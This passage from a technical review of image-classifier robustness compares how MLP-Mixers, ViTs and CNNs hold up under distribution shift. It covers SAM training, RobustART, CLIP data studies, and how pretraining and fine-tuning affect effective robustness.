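Wenzel and colleagues also applied 17 types of corruption to the in-distribution test images to test whether corruption results carry over to natural shifts. The average rank correlation between error on corrupted images and out-of-distribution error was 0.44, almost as high as the 0.49 for error on the uncorrupted in-distribution images. But the correlation fell to 0.01 once they subtracted what in-distribution error already predicts. The Mixers' good results on ImageNet-C in some studies are therefore no reason to expect positive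 effective robustness on new photographs. Accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same group was a much better predictor.

Wenzel and colleagues warn against reading their ranking as a ranking of architectures. They fine-tuned all nine models the same way, but the models had been pretrained with different optimisers, learning-rate schedules and augmentation, and sometimes on different data. ViT-B, for instance, was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. It still had higher errors than DeiT and Swin, which Wenzel and colleagues say needed less data, yet it is also furthest above the line in the table. Its position could come from attention, the extra images or its training recipe, and comparing finished checkpoints can't separate these. The same applies to the Mixer. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that architecture can make a difference, but that these confounding factors rule out a definite answer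 on whether inductive bias helps with distribution shifts in general. They called for experiments designed to isolate its effect.

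## Models trained only on ImageNet-1k

Two studies come closer to isolating the effect of architecture because the researchers trained the CNNs, ViTs and Mixers themselves, mostly on ImageNet-1k alone. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021) used the same simple preprocessing for every model and tested an optimiser that helped Mixers most. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 49 architectures with nearly the same recipe.

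### Mixers without heavy augmentation

Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained six ResNets, six ViTs and six Mixers from random weights on 224-pixel images. Their only augmentation was a random crop and a horizontal flip. Tolstikhin and colleagues had used RandAugment and mixup.

The recipes still differed in training length and optimiser. The ResNets were trained for 90 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimiser for CNNs, while the ViTs and Mixers were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Chen, Hsieh and Gong write that the ResNets converge within 90 epochs and that training them longer has almost no effect.

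Without heavy augmentation, Mixer-B/16 reaches 66.4% clean accuracy, ten points less than with its original recipe. ViT-B/16 reaches 74.6% and ResNet-152 78.5%. The Mixer has the lowest training loss of the three, so its problem is overfitting.

### How SAM works

The team then trained all 18 models again with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, had introduced. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with a low training loss $L(w)$. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

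$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small change to the weights and $\rho$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the worst point in the neighbourhood exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current weights and move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $w+\hat\epsilon$, where $\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\nabla L(w)/\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2$.
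2. Calculate the gradient again at that higher point, return to $w$, and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

SAM's two gradients roughly double the computation for each update. To check whether this extra computation explained the gains, Chen, Hsieh and Gong also trained models without SAM for 600 epochs instead of 300. The longer training changed neither clean accuracy nor robustness.

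SAM looks for flat regions of the loss because networks there tend to do better on new images. Foret and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss in a neighbourhood of the weights plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. This bound assumes that the training images and new images come from the same distribution, so it does not cover corrupted or naturally shifted images.

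### Why Mixers gain the most

The table shows how SAM changed the largest models that Chen, Hsieh and Gong analysed in detail. Curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures how steeply the loss rises in the worst direction.

| Measure | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature without SAM | 179.8 | 738.8 | 1,644.4 |
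| Curvature with SAM | 42.0 | 20.9 | 22.5 |
| Training loss without SAM | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Training loss with SAM | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Clean accuracy without SAM (%) | 78.5 | 74.6 | 66.4 |
| Clean accuracy with SAM (%) | 79.3 | 79.9 | 77.4 |
| ImageNet-C accuracy without SAM (%) | 50.0 | 46.6 | 33.8 |
| ImageNet-C accuracy with SAM (%) | 52.2 | 56.5 | 48.8 |

If the loss is quadratic near the minimum, moving the weights a distance of 0.05 in the direction of highest curvature raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 1644.4 \times 0.05^2 = 2.1$ for the ordinary Mixer, 0.2 for the ordinary ResNet, and 0.03 for the Mixer trained with SAM (own calculation).

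Chen, Hsieh and Gong observe that SAM helps more when an architecture has less built-in structure. They argue that token mixing overfits more easily than attention because it lacks attention's softmax, which turns the scores between patches into positive weights that add up to one. When they removed the softmax from ViT-B/16, its training loss fell from 0.65 to 0.56, but its clean accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.5%. Its curvature rose to 1,236, closer to the Mixer's. This is fairly good evidence that less constrained mixing between patches makes overfitting worse. Hybrid networks, in which a ViT works on the features of a ResNet, gained less from SAM than pure ViTs did, but they started with higher accuracy and so had less room to improve.

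Low curvature can't fully explain the gains. Mixup and RandAugment raised Mixer-B/16 to 76.5%, nearly as much as SAM did, and SAM and augmentation together raised it to 78.1%. In ViT-B/16, the same augmentation improved clean accuracy by five points while more than doubling the curvature, to 1,659. SAM and augmentation both raise the training loss and make the network less sensitive to random changes in its weights.

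The benefit is even larger with fewer training images. On a tenth of ImageNet-1k, SAM raised Mixer-B/16 from 21.0% to 43.5%, and SAM with augmentation raised it to 51.0%. SAM alone raised ResNet-152 from 54.6% to 57.1%. A better recipe therefore makes up for much, but not all, of what the Mixer loses through its weak prior.

The best radius for SAM also depended on the architecture. It was 0.02 to 0.05 for ResNets, 0.2 for ViT-B/16 and 0.6 for Mixer-B/16. At a radius of 0.05, Mixer-B/16 reached only 69.5%. A study that used the ResNet radius for every model would have found that SAM helped Mixers only a little.

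### A line through twelve ResNets

Chen, Hsieh and Gong report clean accuracy and accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C for all 18 architectures trained with SAM, and the improvement over training without it. Subtracting the improvement gives the scores without SAM. The two sets of scores provide twelve ResNets for fitting a baseline line: three depths, each at standard and double width, trained with and without SAM.

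| Shifted test | Slope | Intercept | $R^2$ | Scatter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.86 | −0.44 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.00 | −2.40 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 1.31 | −1.71 | 0.91 | 1.0 |

These values and the effective robustness values below were calculated for this report on the logit scale. The ImageNet-C scores are average accuracies over 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones, so they aren't comparable with the 15-corruption averages from other studies. The ImageNet-R scores are much lower than those of Liu and colleagues (22.2% compared with 35.4% for ResNet-50), probably because Chen, Hsieh and Gong scored predictions over all 1,000 classes, not only the 200 in the test set. Neither difference affects comparisons within their results.

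For example, Mixer-B/16 trained with SAM has a clean accuracy of 77.4%, which is a logit of 1.231. Its predicted logit on ImageNet-C is 1.308 × 1.231 − 1.713 = −0.103, which corresponds to an accuracy of 47.4%. Its measured accuracy is 48.8%, so its effective robustness is +1.4 points.

The next table gives the effective robustness of the SAM-trained Mixers and ViTs whose clean accuracy is within or just outside the ResNets' range of 76.0% to 81.1%.

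| Model with SAM | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 77.4 | −1.2 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Mixer-B/8 | 79.0 | −1.4 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | 78.1 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| ViT-S/14 | 78.8 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +4.1 |
| ViT-S/8 | 81.3 | +0.8 | −2.9 | +0.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +4.2 |

Both Mixers are close to the line on all three tests. On ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the Mixer with 16-pixel patches is slightly above the line and Mixer-B/8, which has 8-pixel patches, is slightly below it, so the architecture has no consistent effect. The leaderboard scores in the previous section, which lacked a clean accuracy, exactly match Chen, Hsieh and Gong's results for Mixer-B/8. Those results supply the missing accuracy, and they put the model below the line on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R.

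The small deficit on ImageNetV2 is more consistent. All twelve Mixers, with and without SAM, are 1.2 to 2.9 points below the line. Most of them have lower clean accuracy than any ResNet, so their values depend on extending the line. But they are still 0.6 to 2.1 points below it if the slope is changed from 0.86 to 0.92, the value from Liu and colleagues' 24 models. The ViTs in the table, trained with the same optimiser and number of epochs, average slightly above the line. This is some evidence that Mixers lose about a point more than expected on newly collected photographs. However, a point is only about 100 of the 10,000 test images, and all the models share those images, so an unlucky test set could affect every Mixer in the same way.

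This baseline covers only one family of CNNs and a five-point range of clean accuracy, and its twelve ResNets are six designs, each trained twice. The results also depend slightly on which ResNets are included. Mixer-B/16's effective robustness on ImageNet-C is +1.0 with only the standard-width ResNets and +1.7 with only the ResNets trained without SAM. Differences of one or two points on ImageNet-C therefore mean very little. The ImageNet-R line is also approximate, because the clean accuracies cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, not just those in ImageNet-R.

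### SAM's gains mostly follow the line

SAM raised Mixer-B/16's clean accuracy by 11.0 points, from 66.4% to 77.4%, and its ImageNet-C accuracy by 15.0 points. Chen, Hsieh and Gong interpret the larger relative gain on ImageNet-C (44%, against 17% on clean images) as an improvement in robustness beyond the improvement in clean accuracy. But ImageNet-C accuracy also rises faster than clean accuracy among ordinary ResNets. On the ResNet trend line, the same rise in clean accuracy goes with a rise of 16.9 points on ImageNet-C, slightly more than the Mixer gained.

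The same calculation for ViT-B/16 predicts a rise of 9.8 points, and the actual rise was 9.9. SAM therefore made both networks much better on corrupted images without clearly increasing their effective robustness. On ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, the Mixer gained 1.7 points more than the line predicts. But the Mixer started at 66.4%, almost ten points below the weakest ResNet, so an error in the line's slope could explain differences of this size.

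### Smaller patches help on clean images but not on corrupted ones

Without SAM, reducing the patch size gives a pattern that doesn't fit a single line at all.

| Model without SAM | Clean (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/32 | 62.5 | 47.6 | 14.6 | 33.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4 | 50.8 | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Mixer-B/8 | 68.6 | 53.9 | 14.3 | 32.0 |
| Mixer-S/32 | 63.9 | 49.5 | 15.9 | 35.2 |
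| Mixer-S/16 | 68.8 | 54.8 | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| Mixer-S/8 | 70.2 | 56.1 | 15.4 | 34.6 |

As Mixer-B's patch size decreases from 32 to 8 pixels, clean accuracy rises by 6.1 points and ImageNetV2 accuracy by 6.3. ImageNet-R accuracy stays about the same, and ImageNet-C accuracy falls by 1.8 points. If the ResNet trend line holds at accuracies this low, ImageNet-C accuracy should have risen by about seven points. The smaller Mixer-S models follow the same pattern.

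Smaller patches therefore help with new photographs of the same kind but not with corrupted images or drawings. One possible reason is that a Mixer with small patches relies more on fine detail, which noise and blur destroy and which drawings often lack. Overfitting may also contribute. Reducing the patch size from 32 to 8 pixels increases the number of patches per image from 49 to 784. Each token-mixing network in Mixer-B then has 16 times as many weights (own calculation, ignoring biases), which could fit accidental patterns in the training images. Accuracy for each corruption would help to test the first explanation, but Chen, Hsieh and Gong don't report it.

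ViTs show a similar pattern, so it isn't specific to token mixing. The table gives effective robustness on ImageNet-C for all SAM-trained models with these patch sizes. The models with 32-pixel patches and Mixer-S have clean accuracies below the range of the ResNets.

| Model with SAM | 32-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-S | +8.4 | +2.3 | −2.3 |
| Mixer-B | +7.3 | +1.4 | −1.6 |
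| ViT-S | +10.2 | +4.3 | +0.4 |
| ViT-B | +9.9 | +4.2 | – |

Patch size has a larger effect in this table than the choice between attention and token mixing. The size of the effect is uncertain for 32-pixel patches, but going from 16 to 8 pixels lowers effective robustness by 3.9 points for ViT-S and 3.0 for Mixer-B, and those models require little or no extrapolation of the line. Effective robustness on ImageNet-R also falls as patches get smaller in both families, from more than +3 points at 32 pixels to about −2 or −3 at 8 pixels.

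### Attention compared with token mixing

Mixer-S/16 and ViT-S/32, both trained without SAM, have almost the same clean accuracy (68.8% and 68.4%), so their robustness can be compared directly, without a fitted line. Their ImageNetV2 accuracies are also close, at 54.8% and 54.3%. But the Mixer is less accurate than the ViT on ImageNet-C (35.6% versus 43.3%) and ImageNet-R (15.9% versus 19.0%).

Most of the gap of nearly eight points between Mixer-S/16 and ViT-S/32 on corrupted images seems to come from patch size rather than attention. The ViT has larger patches, which are associated with higher effective robustness on corruptions in both families. Between models of the same size class and patch size, the ViT's advantage in the previous table is only 1.8 to 2.8 points. Without SAM, it ranges from 0.9 to 3.2 points over the same five pairs (own calculation).

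The ViTs' remaining advantage of two or three points is consistent across the pairs, which is better evidence that attention has an effect than any single comparison. The ViTs have no such advantage on ImageNet-R, and even on ImageNet-C, a change of optimiser can reverse the order.

The optimiser is GSAM, from *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* (2022). The paper points out that a sharp minimum can still have a low loss at the nearby point that SAM checks. GSAM therefore also reduces the surrogate gap, which is the difference between the loss at that point and the loss at the current weights. It does this by adding a small uphill step on the ordinary loss, in a direction that leaves the loss at the nearby point almost unchanged.

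Replacing SAM with GSAM raised Mixer-B/16's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 77.8%, but raised its accuracy by 5.6 points on ImageNet-C and 3.6 points on ImageNet-R. A ResNet-101 trained with SGD has the same clean accuracy but scores 48.5% on ImageNet-C, compared with the Mixer's 54.4%. Relative to the line through the twelve ResNets, the Mixer's effective robustness rises to +6.2 points on ImageNet-C and +4.2 on ImageNet-R, but stays slightly negative on ImageNetV2, at −0.7.

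For ViT-B/16, by contrast, GSAM raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered ImageNet-C accuracy by 0.8, so its effective robustness on ImageNet-C fell from +4.2 to +1.1 points (own calculations). All five Mixers in the paper gained between 5 and 7 points on ImageNet-C when GSAM replaced SAM, while none of the four ViTs gained more than 2.

The optimiser may not be the only difference. Nearly all the paper's Mixer scores for AdamW and SAM match those of Chen, Hsieh and Gong to the last decimal place, which suggests that it reused their results and trained new models only with GSAM. If so, other changes to the training code could have contributed to the gains. Either way, the architecture and training images were the same, so something in the training recipe moved these Mixers several points off the ResNet line.

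### A closer match under adversarial training

Chen, Hsieh and Gong also trained nine of the architectures, again with and without SAM, on images altered to fool the network by changing each pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 255. These runs include two groups of three models with similar clean accuracy. The last column gives accuracy on test images altered by a ten-step attack of the same strength.

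| Model with SAM and adversarial training | Clean (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 73.6 | 60.4 | 29.5 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| ViT-S/16 | 73.2 | 60.2 | 28.4 | 47.5 | 58.0 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.9 | 60.2 | 29.0 | 45.9 | 59.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.1 | 56.6 | 27.0 | 42.7 | 54.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 69.9 | 55.7 | 26.0 | 46.4 | 54.0 |
| Mixer-B/32 | 69.3 | 54.7 | 26.3 | 43.7 | 54.5 |

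In the group with about 73.5% clean accuracy, the three architectures are within two points of each other on every test. The largest difference is under attack, where the Mixer leads the ViT by 1.8 points. On ImageNet-C, the ViT leads the Mixer by 1.6 points. The architectures in the other group differ a little more, with the ViT 3.7 points ahead of the ResNet on ImageNet-C, but the Mixer is again close to the ResNet.

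These matches are among the best evidence here that weak priors have little effect on accuracy under shift, because they don't depend on a fitted line. They also show that the training recipe can matter a lot. Compared with SAM training on ordinary images, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-101, ViT-S/16 and Mixer-B/16 by 3.5 to 5.0 points but raised their ImageNet-R accuracy by 3.6 to 4.3 points. It moved all three models off the ImageNet-R line, to about nine points above it, despite their different architectures (own calculation, with the line extended about three points below its range).

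### RobustART's ranking

RobustART, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, covers 37 CNNs, ten transformers and two Mixers. For the main comparison, they trained every network on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs with random crops, flips, colour changes and label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less than certain. They trained the CNNs with SGD, but SGD failed for the transformers and Mixers, so they trained those with AdamW at a lower learning rate.

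Tang and colleagues concluded that, at comparable model sizes, CNNs are the most robust to natural noise, followed by transformers and then Mixers. They count both the corruptions in ImageNet-C and the photographs in ImageNet-A as natural noise. This ranking would suggest a strong prior helps under distribution shift.

The models rank similarly on clean accuracy and ImageNet-C. ResNeXt-101 and a wide ResNet-101 are first and second on both, and ResNet-152 is in the top five on both. Mixer-B/16 reaches 62.6% clean accuracy and ViT-B/16 reaches 66.7%, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. Tang and colleagues compare models of similar size but don't adjust for these differences in clean accuracy.

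Tang and colleagues' ImageNet-C score complicates the adjustment because it is probably average accuracy, or one minus the unnormalised error, although they define it as one minus the mCE. By that definition, their ResNet-50 score of 41.4% would mean an mCE of 58.6%, but the usual figure for a network with nearly the same clean accuracy is 76.7%. The score is much closer to the 39.2% accuracy on corrupted images that Benz and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50.

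On that assumption, the line through 13 CNNs from the section on corruptions gives the following values (own calculation). MobileNetV3 is a small CNN designed for phones, and the version used here is 1.4 times the standard width.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score (%) | Predicted (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 41.4 | 42.5 | −1.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 69.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | −0.6 |
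| ViT-B/16 | 66.7 | 30.0 | 27.4 | +2.6 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 62.6 | 26.6 | 22.7 | +3.9 |

The adjustment reverses the ranking, putting Mixer-B/16 first and ResNet-50 last. However, the differences are too small to establish the new order, since the CNNs scatter around this line by 3.4 points and few have clean accuracies as low as the Mixer's. If the scores are one minus the mCE, all three large models are at least ten points above the line, but their order doesn't change. A direct comparison also supports the adjustment. MobileNetV3 has 2.5 points more clean accuracy than ViT-B/16 but practically the same ImageNet-C score, so a CNN has no visible advantage over a ViT of similar clean accuracy.

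On ImageNet-A, Mixer-B/16 scores 2.7%, ViT-B/16 3.9% and ResNet-50 2.1%. The Mixer's lead over ResNet-50 is not evidence of robustness, because the dataset was built by removing images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly.

### Is one recipe fair to every architecture?

When two models share a training recipe, better augmentation can't explain a difference between them. But a recipe can suit one architecture much better than another. With RobustART's shared recipe, ResNet-50 reaches about its usual clean accuracy, while Mixer-B/16 ends up almost 14 points below the 76.4% that Tolstikhin and colleagues reached with their own recipe on the same images. ViT-B/16 reaches 75.1% in RobustART when Tang and colleagues use a recipe designed for ViTs, 8.5 points more than with the shared recipe.

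The ViT recipe also raises ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score from 30.0% to 41.5%, practically the same as ResNet-50's 41.4%. This removes the CNN's lead without any change in architecture or training images. However, the ViT's effective robustness is only +1.2 points with this recipe, slightly less than before (own calculation), so most of the improvement comes from higher clean accuracy.

Some training techniques help Mixers far more than CNNs. Tang and colleagues tested AugMix, an augmentation that blends several randomly altered copies of each training image. It raised Mixer-B/16's ImageNet-C score from 26.6% to 40.3%, but ResNet-50's only from 41.4% to 44.3%. The gap between them shrank from 14.8 points to 4.0.

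AugMix probably helps the Mixer partly by reducing overfitting, which should also raise clean accuracy. If the Mixer's effective robustness relative to the CNN line stayed the same, its clean accuracy would have to rise from 62.6% to about 73% for it to reach 40.3% (own calculation). Tang and colleagues give the clean accuracy after AugMix only in a chart, so it is hard to separate the effect of reduced overfitting from a gain in effective robustness.

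They do give exact figures for a form of adversarial training in which half of each batch is altered images and the other half is the originals. It raised Mixer-B/16's clean accuracy to 68.3% and its ImageNet-C score to 38.4%. The line predicts 29.6% at that clean accuracy, so effective robustness rose from +3.9 to +8.8 points. ViT-B/16's effective robustness rose similarly, from +2.6 to +10.4 (own calculation). As in the work of Chen, Hsieh and Gong, changing the training recipe moved a Mixer and a ViT in the same direction, and by more than the difference between the two models.

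Other comparisons of CNNs and transformers confirm that the shared recipe affects the ranking. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S with the same transformer-style recipe in 2021. The transformer was more accurate on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, the opposite of what RobustART's ranking would suggest, and the difference seemed to come from attention. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on shifts of increasing strength. It found that, with the same training data, ConvNeXt was more robust than a basic ViT of similar size but less robust than DeiT3, a ViT with a modern recipe, despite having higher clean accuracy than DeiT3.

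## Whether training data or architecture moves models off the line

Researchers can separate the effects of data and architecture with two experiments. They can train the same architecture on different images, in which case any change in effective robustness comes from the images, though the effect might differ for another architecture. They can also train different architectures on the same images. Any difference in effective robustness then comes from the architecture or from changes to the training recipe that were needed to make each network train, and it may disappear on a larger dataset.

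Neither experiment alone shows whether a weak prior makes a network depend more on its training data. That requires varying both. If $\rho(A, D)$ is the effective robustness of architecture $A$ after training on dataset $D$, the quantity of interest is the interaction

$$\big[\rho(\text{Mixer}, D_{\text{large}}) - \rho(\text{Mixer}, D_{\text{small}})\big] - \big[\rho(\text{CNN}, D_{\text{large}}) - \rho(\text{CNN}, D_{\text{small}})\big].$$

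A positive value means the larger dataset adds more effective robustness to the Mixer than to the CNN. Tolstikhin and colleagues' experiment on subsets of JFT-300M doesn't show whether this happens, because the faster rise in their Mixers' clean accuracy may only have moved the models along the line.

### Captions or images

Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. The original CLIP models, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, lose about 6. CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of the smaller drop: the size of the training set, the choice of images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss trains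 a network to give similar features to an image and its own caption, and dissimilar features to mismatched pairs.

Earlier results rule out dataset size as the cause of effective robustness. Taori, Miller and their colleagues found that training on random subsets of a dataset lowers clean accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues collected the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. For 94% of these images, the text contains the name of the correct class. They trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier on the images and class labels, both with a ResNet-50 image encoder. On most natural shifts, the two models followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised the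 CLIP model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

The captions didn't help clean accuracy much either. The CLIP model reached 31.5% with the full Flickr text and 50.5% with a fixed phrase containing the class name instead, compared with 48.7% for the ordinary classifier.

The reverse test kept a more varied set of images and removed nearly all the language. Fang and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 pretrained with SimCLR on about 15 million YFCC images without their captions. SimCLR teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair. They fine-tuned the network as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% clean accuracy and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

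The contrastive loss was not responsible either, because networks trained with several contrastive methods on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred experiments, some prompts raised effective robustness, but by no more than replacing some of CLIP's answers with random guesses would.

Random guesses can increase effective robustness because the baseline is curved. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) fits an ImageNetV2 line with a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.49, which predicts 64% shifted accuracy for a model with 76% clean accuracy. If half the model's answers become random guesses, its clean and shifted accuracies fall to about 38% and 32%. The line predicts only 28% shifted accuracy at 38% clean accuracy, so the model now has an effective robustness of almost +4 points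 (own calculation).

Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's effective robustness. For architecture, they relied on the original CLIP study, which found that neither architecture nor size affected the robustness of its models. Their own experiments therefore show that training images can move a ResNet or a ViT off the ImageNet line, but not that every architecture would move equally far. Shi and colleagues' correction for different training data shows that part of the departure from the line occurs because ImageNet's clean test images are unlike YFCC's.

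### How fine-tuning removes the gain

CLIP can classify ImageNet images without being trained on ImageNet, but a pretrained Mixer is normally fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, which can cancel the effect of the pretraining images on effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues tracked this change by measuring accuracy on clean and shifted data after every epoch of fine-tuning.

They first took six CNNs pretrained on ImageNet (AlexNet, a small VGG, three ResNets and a wide ResNet), fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and tested them for shift on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. All six had substantial effective robustness during fine-tuning. It rose at first, peaked, and gradually disappeared as the networks converged. The same designs trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

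BiT models, a family of large ResNets, also lost their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 during fine-tuning after being pretrained on JFT. However, one of these models still had some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet at the end of fine-tuning. The pattern changed little with the learning rate, the loss function, or whether the whole network or only its last layer was fine-tuned.

Effective robustness can vanish even while a model improves on both test sets. For example, a hypothetical network might have 70% clean accuracy and 61% on ImageNetV2 partway through fine-tuning. The line from the same paper predicts 57.2%, so the network's effective robustness is +3.8 points. By the end of fine-tuning, it has 80% clean accuracy and 68.8% on ImageNetV2, which is what the line predicts. Its ImageNetV2 accuracy has risen by 7.8 points, less than the 11.6 points expected of an ordinary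 model with the same gain in clean accuracy.

At its peak, a robust network also made different mistakes from standard models. Of the ImageNet test images that every standard model got wrong, the best BiT model classified 237 (about 10%) correctly. Andreassen and colleagues found no common pattern in these images. After convergence, the BiT model's errors overlapped with those of the standard models about as much as the standard models' errors overlapped with one another.

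To test whether the network loses its robustness because it forgets what it learned in pretraining, the team mixed ImageNet images back in while fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. By the time the network reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without the added images, but its effective robustness was no higher. Fine-tuning on only the hardest CIFAR-10 images did increase effective robustness, but it lowered final accuracy.

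A fully fine-tuned Mixer that lies on the ImageNetV2 line could therefore have been well above it earlier in fine-tuning. Its final position doesn't show that the pretraining data had no effect, or that its architecture prevented it from benefiting. Larger networks also had higher peaks in these experiments, so comparing a small Mixer with a large ResNet would not be a fair test of architecture, even if both had the same pretraining data.

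### Quantity and variety

The peaks in Andreassen and colleagues' experiments also depended on the pretraining data. On CIFAR-10.1, they were higher after pretraining on ImageNet-21k than on ImageNet-1k, and higher still with JFT. Larger random subsets of JFT gave higher peaks, up to a plateau that the team suspects was due to the fixed number of training steps. But the three datasets differ in both size and variety, so their ranking doesn't show which matters.

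In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues varied these properties separately. They pretrained mostly standard CNNs on altered versions of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and fine-tuned them on iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset. The shifted images came from cameras at new locations. They scored the networks by macro F1 instead of accuracy, so their results aren't directly comparable with effective robustness measured in accuracy points.

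The number of pretraining images had the clearest effect, and using fewer lowered the whole line of fine-tuned models. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number in the fine-tuning set, still gave a noticeable improvement over training from scratch, but pretraining on 5,000 gave none.

Other changes mattered less:

- **Coarser labels.** Merging the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 232 reduced robustness slightly, and going down to 37 made little further difference. Networks pretrained with only five very broad classes were still more robust than those trained from scratch.
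- **Different subjects.** Pretraining on ImageNet's objects gave about the same robustness as pretraining on its animals, although the final task was to identify animals.
- **More classes or more images per class.** With the total fixed at 60,000 images, it made no difference whether the researchers used four times as many classes or four times as many images of each. The result was the same with 300,000 images.

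Including more subclasses, such as more dog breeds within a class of dogs, had no effect either. The source of the images did matter when they were computer-generated fractals. Pre-training on fractals gave some benefit over training from scratch, but much less robustness than pre-training on natural-looking images, even with ten times as many fractals.

Fang and colleagues ruled out training-set size, which seems to contradict this result, but the two groups changed different quantities. Training a model on more images for its final task moves it along the line, while pre-training it on more images from another source can move it off the line. The groups also define variety differently. Fang and colleagues mean the difference between ImageNet and a broad collection of web photographs, while Ramanujan and colleagues mostly mean the number of classes or subclasses drawn from within one dataset.

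The finding about data quantity may not extend to ImageNet classifiers. Ramanujan and colleagues chose iWildCam because Miller and colleagues had found an especially large benefit from pretraining there. That benefit also lasted through fine-tuning, unlike the gains on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. The robustness a pretrained Mixer keeps after fine-tuning may therefore depend more on the shift than on the number of pretraining images.

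### Failures that pretraining can and can't repair

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) compared shifts directly in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They fitted baseline lines to 78 timm models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then measured how far 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models were from these lines. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the pretrained models were far above the line. On ImageNetV2, none exceeded it by more than 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image–text pairs. The standard error is about half a point per model, so the highest of the 55 values is probably partly due to chance.

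Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple linear classifier. It has weights $w$, and each training example has an input $x$ and a label $y$ of +1 or −1. The gradient of its logistic loss is

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y\,x}{1+e^{\,y\,w^\top x}}.$$

Every term is a multiple of one of the inputs, so gradient descent can change the weights only in directions in which the training inputs vary. If the inputs lie in a subspace $W$ and the loss has a minimum, training with a suitable learning rate converges to

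$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \operatorname{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}.$$

The part $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the training data. Training never changes the other part, which is the component of the initial weights perpendicular to $W$.

Suppose one input feature records darkness, and all the training photographs were taken in daylight, so its value is always zero. Training then leaves the weight on that feature at its starting value. A random starting value may cause errors at night, but pretraining on photographs from all hours can supply a better one. Now suppose another feature records whether an animal is indoors, and most cats in the training photographs are indoors while most dogs are outdoors. Training determines the weight on this feature, so the model will learn to associate cats with indoor scenes regardless of pretraining.

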